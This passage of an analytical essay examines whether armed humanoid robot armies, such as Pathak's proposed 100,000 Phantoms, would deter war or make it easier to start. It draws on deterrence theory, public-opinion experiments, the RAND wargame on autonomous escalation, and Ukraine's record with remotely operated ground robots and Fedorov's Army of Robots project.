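The talks are some evidence of willingness to accept limits, since a government that accepts none has little reason to discuss them. But Trump opposed global AI rules on the day of the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Pathak says rivals refuse to copy American restraint, but the United States has itself been among the countries refusing restraint at the UN.

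### What 100,000 robots would need in order to deter

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack, and theorists usually distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens severe retaliation, such as a nuclear strike. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack will fail. Robots with rifles can't destroy a city within hours, so they would have to deter mainly by denial, which makes Pathak's comparison with nuclear weapons a poor one.

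A robot force can deter an opponent only if the opponent knows about it and believes it works. Pathak accepts this, since he wants the army to demonstrate its robots. But a robot, unlike a nuclear missile, can be fooled by someone hiding under a cardboard box, and each convincing public test would help the enemy learn such tricks.

The force must also survive an enemy's first strike, and cheap drones are a serious threat to it. At the MK-1's price of about $150,000, 100,000 Phantoms would cost $15 billion. If an enemy needed ten small explosive drones at $500 each to destroy one robot, destroying the whole force would cost $500 million, a thirtieth of its purchase price. Even at $20,000 per robot, Pathak's long-term goal, the army would spend four times as much as the enemy. Ten drones per robot is a guess. Robots inside buildings would be harder to hit, but robots stored together in a few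 depots would be easier. A single software flaw might also disable the whole force.

A force that is powerful in an attack but easy to destroy in storage can make a crisis more dangerous, because each side has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop deterrence theory, called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Dispersing the robots and keeping them in shelters would reduce the danger but cost more.

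Finally, the opponent must believe that the owner will actually fight. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence*, published in 1966, that the small American garrison in West Berlin was useful because its soldiers could die. It had no hope of stopping the Soviet army, but its deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. A garrison of Phantoms would be a much weaker tripwire, because no president has to avenge a robot. (Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that small tripwire forces have a poor record anyway, so this may be a smaller loss than it sounds.)

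Cheap weapons can also make a threat more believable. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *Cheap fights, credible threats* that drones let a country fight for a long time at low cost, so an opponent can't count on outlasting it. She surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly gestures were less convincing than deterrence theory usually assumes. Her argument supports Pathak's claim better than the nuclear comparison does. But it concerns aircraft, and officers' survey answers are only indirect evidence of what governments would do.

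Robots could plausibly deter by denial if they were cheap, dispersed and already in place on ground that the enemy wanted to take. A defensive line of small tracked machines with heavy machine guns fits that description better than 100,000 humanoids do. A hundred thousand Phantoms in California would not deter an invasion of Taiwan unless ships and aircraft could deliver them in time.

### Do leaders fight more readily when no soldiers are at risk?

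TechCentral.ie's *US army eyes rollout of robots with human-like capabilities* (2025) reported Pathak's prediction alongside a warning from unnamed experts that humanoid robots could make military action more likely by reducing its perceived risks. Van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots and Senator Gallego make much the same claim. None of them cited a study, but some relevant research exists.

Part of the claim depends on how casualties affect public support. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. If that pattern held for robots, cutting an army's casualties by 90% would raise support for a war by about 15 points, enough to turn a narrow majority against it into a majority for it. But two wars are a small sample, and later research on Iraq found that people tolerate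 casualties better when they expect to win.

To separate the effect of the weapon from everything else that happens in a war, James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran a series of experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). Americans read about possible military operations that used different forces, such as drones or ground troops, and said whether they approved. The results give the critics some support, because drones did affect approval, but the effect was uneven and depended partly on what the operation was for.

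Horowitz, the former defence official, tested attitudes to autonomous weapons in two survey experiments published in 2016. Americans became much more willing to use such weapons when told that this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Pathak makes both arguments, and both seem to persuade the public, though the experiments did not test whether they are correct.

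These studies measure what voters say about hypothetical wars, but the critics' claim is about leaders. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" within about 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya didn't count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. The campaign used piloted aircraft as well as drones, so robots weren't the cause. But a president with a robot army could use the same argument for a ground invasion, which until now has always put large numbers of American soldiers in danger.

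No study has tested how leaders would use armed ground robots. Some would probably order raids they would otherwise have rejected, particularly small ones. It is less clear that they would start large wars, because robots don't remove the expense, the risk of losing or the enemy's ability to bomb cities at home.

### When the enemy destroys a machine

Robots could also make a crisis less likely to escalate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone over the Gulf. Trump approved a strike and then called it off, saying killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if the Iranians had killed a crew.

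For *Wargame of Drones*, published in 2022, MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national-security professionals through a simulated crisis in which an opponent shot down either a drone or an aircraft with people on board. The groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a separate survey experiment supported the result. But Lin-Greenberg also noted that most earlier researchers expected drones to make leaders more willing to start a conflict.

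Robot armies could both deter war and make it easier to start, and the net result depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have ten armed incidents a year with crewed forces, and that each has a 2% chance of leading to war. If robots halve that chance but triple the number of incidents, the expected number of wars rises from 0.2 a year to 0.3. If they halve the chance but increase incidents by only 50%, it falls to 0.15. Nobody has good estimates of either effect for ground robots.

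Lin-Greenberg's result also fits an unarmed drone better than a Phantom with a rifle. If a Phantom crosses a border and kills four guards before it is destroyed, the government that sent it has lost only a machine and may show restraint, but the government whose guards died has much less reason to.

His finding also counts against the idea that robot armies would deter war. If a government won't escalate over lost robots, its enemy can destroy them fairly safely, so the restraint that lowers the danger of escalation also makes the robots less frightening to attack.

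Letting the robots choose their targets adds a separate danger. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 paper from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame set in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The paper also raised the concern that machines are worse than people at recognising when the other side is trying to de-escalate. One game is weak evidence. The objection applies specifically to Pathak's exception for urgent cases, because requiring an operator to approve each shot gives both governments a little more time to notice a mistake.

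### What Ukraine's ground robots have done

Ukraine provides much better evidence about armed ground robots than Foundation does. Its machines carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet. In April, President Zelensky had reported 22,000 for the previous three months together. Many of these missions bring up supplies or evacuate the wounded, but some robots also fight:

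- **Late 2024.** Near Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region, a National Guard brigade attacked with dozens of ground robots and small flying drones, and no infantry. Some of the robots fired machine guns and others laid or cleared mines, according to Defence Blog's *Robots replace infantry in Ukraine’s Kharkiv offensive*.
- **Summer 2025.** A single robot with a heavy machine gun defended a crossroads for 45 days. Drones overhead spotted the attackers and a remote operator received the targeting data, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). The robot cost between $10,000 and $30,000, so an army could buy at least five for the price of one MK-1.
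- **April 2026.** Zelensky announced that robots and drones alone had captured a Russian position for the first time, as Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026) reported. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade had already claimed something very similar in 2025.
- **November 2026.** Ukraine sent 28 robots at Russian lines near Lyman. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal lists 18 with anti-tank weapons, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives. Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

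Ukraine lost no infantry in the November attack, which is a large benefit even in a defeat. The attack also supports the earlier worry about cost, since cheap flying drones stopped a force of ground robots in the open.

People controlled these robots remotely. Software helps some operators spot people and movement at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute, and some robots may drive part of the way by themselves. But none of these operations shows a ground robot deciding whom to kill.

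An assault filmed in the summer of 2025 shows why the operator matters. According to Deccan Herald, one robot blew itself up at a Russian trench while others waited nearby. A sheet of cardboard reading "We want to surrender" then appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers climbed out and walked to the Ukrainian lines. Current software could probably read the sign in a clear picture, but developers who had trained it to recognise surrender by raised hands and white flags might never have tested it on a cardboard sign.

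The robots' effect on casualties is less certain than it appears in headlines. NC13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's strike-robot unit, says that it has saved 6,000 lives. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, explains that this figure counts the people whom robots replaced on strike missions. Destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sends two exploding robots instead. Most of those soldiers would presumably have survived. The total is also hard to reproduce, because the unit reports just over 400 strikes, which at eight people each would make about 3,200. Even so, if only one in twenty of those 3,200 would have died, the unit's robots saved about 160 lives.

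### Fedorov's Army of Robots

On 26 September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July, launched a project called the Army of Robots at a technology conference in Lviv. He called for a "new Manhattan Project". "We want to eventually substitute our infantry with these robots," he told Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*. The project is private and linked to a company he is founding with backing from Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software firm Palantir.

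Fedorov wants a humanoid to strike a Russian soldier within six months. Within a year, he wants robots and drones to take a Russian position together, without infantry. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) describes them as working "under shared algorithms". Ukraine has already taken positions without infantry, so the shared algorithms would be the new part. Fedorov's published goals leave open whether software would only coordinate the machines' movements while people choose the targets, or would choose the targets too.

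He would first use humanoids to reload a machine gun, change a battery or install a sensor. These jobs make good use of a robot's hands, and none requires it to choose whom to shoot. Fedorov expects a humanoid to cost $40,000 to $70,000 at first and $10,000 to $20,000 in mass production, according to the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, which cites an interview with Forbes Ukraine. The machine did not yet have a prototype, and Pathak's experience suggests treating these forecasts with caution.

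### What changes for a defender short of soldiers

The critics' objection that robthe armies make war easier to start is weakest in Ukraine's case. Ukraine is fighting because Russia invaded, not because robots made war easier to choose, and it now has too few soldiers to hold its lines comfortably. Refusing to arm robots would not prevent a war that has already begun, and would mean sending more people into the trenches.

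Ukraine is short of people to operate remote-controlled robots, but operators can work from a shelter, and someone too badly wounded to return to the infantry may be able to do the job. Jamming is harder to solve, and 24 Kanal calls it the main obstacle to larger robot assaults because hills and vegetation already weaken signals near the ground. It recommends optical fibre or some AI control. A robot allowed to keep fighting without a signal would be less dangerous in a trench line that civilians have left than in a town, but it could still shoot someone who was surrendering.

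Robots in a defender's trenches might also deter a future attack, since an invader would have to fight through them without wearing down human troops. No one can test this in Ukraine while the war continues. Russia has kept fighting despite Ukraine's robots, but deterring a government from starting a war is usually easier than making it abandon one in which it has already lost so many people.

But an invader can be short of soldiers too. Russia's call-up of reservists in 2022 was so unpopular that hundreds of thousands of people left the country. Robots that spare Ukraine from drafting more men could also spare Russia from another call-up and let it keep attacking for longer.
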